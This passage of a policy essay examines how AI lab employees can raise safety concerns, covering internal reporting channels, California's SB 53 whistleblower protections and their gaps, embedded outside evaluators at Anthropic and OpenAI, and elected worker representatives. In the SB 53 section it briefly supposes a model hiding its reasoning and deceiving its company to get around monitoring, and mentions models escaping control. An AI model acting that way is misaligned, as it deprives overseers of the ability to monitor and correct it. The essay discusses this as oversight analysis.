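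In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), companies reported very different channels for staff to raise concerns. One company named its human resources department and the authorities. Another also listed board members, a compliance officer, company lawyers and an independent third party. An engineer with a complaint about her own managers may trust only the independent third party.

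*Call on AI Companies* also reports that interviews with current and former insiders suggest many don't know, understand or trust their company's channels. One said of the procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly." Others suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make work harder. Morrison and Milliken described the same two reasons for silence. However, the appeal doesn't give a number for "many," and its organizers were campaigning for better channels.

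AIWI's anonymous survey of lab staff, which it developed with Coventry University, could supply the number. AIWI promised a report but doesn't appear to have released any results. It also says it won't compare or rank companies. That may encourage loyal employees to answer, but it would leave them unable to tell whether their own employer's hotline works well.

In most of the cases AIWI has collected, people first raised their concern inside the company and went outside after that failed. This supports improving internal channels, but it can't show how often the existing ones fail, because problems that managers fix after a quiet complaint rarely reach a whistleblowers' organization. AIWI also found that insiders were increasingly taking concerns to journalists anonymously instead of speaking out by name. The dismissals of October 2026, which followed a leak investigation, have presumably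 given staff further reason to doubt that any channel is safe.

### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives lab employees rights that don't depend on a company's goodwill. It protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, for instance to the state's attorney general. Such violations include a large developer making a false statement about catastrophic risk or failing to follow its own published safety framework. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that employees previously had no legal protection for correcting such false statements.

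The act also lets "covered employees" report a danger even when no law has been broken. These are staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher almost certainly qualifies, but a pretraining engineer who notices the same danger may not, and a court might have to decide.

The largest developers (more than $500 million in annual revenue) must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. Under the California Labor Code, they must give the person who made a report monthly updates and tell the board about reports every quarter. Because the company has to respond, these rules address employees' sense that reporting is futile as well as their fear of doing it. But nothing explicitly forbids a company from trying to identify who sent a report, which would be easier if few people can use the channel.

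SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

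A researcher who finds that a model has begun to hide its reasoning could have trouble showing that her concern meets this definition. She knows that monitoring has become less reliable, but she can't say which disaster will follow or how many people it would kill. She has a stronger case if the model deceived the company outside a test to get around the company's monitoring, and this clearly raised catastrophic risk. The company must report such an incident to the state, and if it doesn't, any employee can report that failure.

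The definition also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* points out that atomic bomb tests in Nevada were lawful and still killed people. The definition would therefore do little to help staff who objected to the Pentagon's plans for AI.

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 don't cover contractors, though AI companies often use them to test models. Early drafts covered contractors and board members, but a late amendment removed both, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law doesn't protect outside evaluators either. It also doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the public or the press, even when the danger is imminent, and it doesn't name outside safety groups such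 as METR as recipients for reports.

The state can fine a company $10,000 for retaliation, which a company at the revenue threshold earns in about ten minutes. The employee's own lawsuit is a bigger deterrent because she can recover damages and legal fees. Also, once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have fired her anyway. That burden of proof would matter whenever a lab says it fired a critic for mishandling information.

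Whoever receives a report also has to understand it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* says that the attorney general's office was hiring an AI expert, but the institute notes that the office has no clear mandate to step in if a company is breaking no law, so an employee could follow every rule and the office might still not act. There is no public record of a lab employee using the new protections, though a successful anonymous report might never become public.

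### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Anthropic moved first, announcing in October that a METR team had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV (*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architectures.

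Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report under older terms. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review altogether, but it removed nothing. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, still needs approval to publish.

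A company's right to redact can make an outside review harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but said the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that this project began before the embedded program and was separate from it. Skeptical readers still have to take the report on trust, though trusting METR is an improvement on trusting Anthropic.

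OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. Apollo Research, one of its four assessors, will place six people in the company for four months, so its conclusions probably won't appear until 2027. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. He welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI linked the program to the less demanding White House accord instead of to that pledge.

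Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programs exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Whether evaluators can talk freely with staff matters more to a lab's internal culture than what they may publish, though publication matters more to the public. An engineer who otherwise hears only from colleagues gets an outside opinion when an evaluator asks her over lunch why she trusts a monitor, even if no report mentions the conversation. Anthropic's arrangement makes such conversations fairly easy, while OpenAI's makes them difficult for anyone who isn't on the approved list. Even at Anthropic, six evaluators will meet few of the more than 5,000 employees.

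The evaluators may also share the staff's assumptions. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially, but that doesn't cover friendships or shared reading. Both companies choose their own evaluators. The published plans cover models, monitoring and safeguards, so nobody has the job of finding out whether staff feel able to disagree.

### Elected representatives

*Researchers United?*, a Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist, suggests that lab employees press for an elected seat on the board and for works councils, through which staff in some countries formally advise management. It argues that staff often notice risks before executives do, have less pride invested in past decisions, and are so hard to replace that leaders would have to listen. To the worry that this would slow a company down, it replies that firms that share power well can become more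 competitive. No frontier lab is known to have adopted either idea.

German law has long given workers board seats at large companies. Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer concluded in a 2022 review that such arrangements had small effects, but they mostly covered research on wages, investment and productivity, not on whether workers raised more objections.

An elected representative would also speak for the majority. If a tenth of the staff want to stop training new models, they would lose an election for a single board seat but would probably win one place on a ten-member council elected by proportional voting. At OpenAI in November 2023, a staff representative would almost certainly have voted to keep Altman, and the board might have learned before dismissing him how employees would react. Many employees were about to sell their shares, so few would have welcomed a warning from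 their representative that AI was moving too fast.
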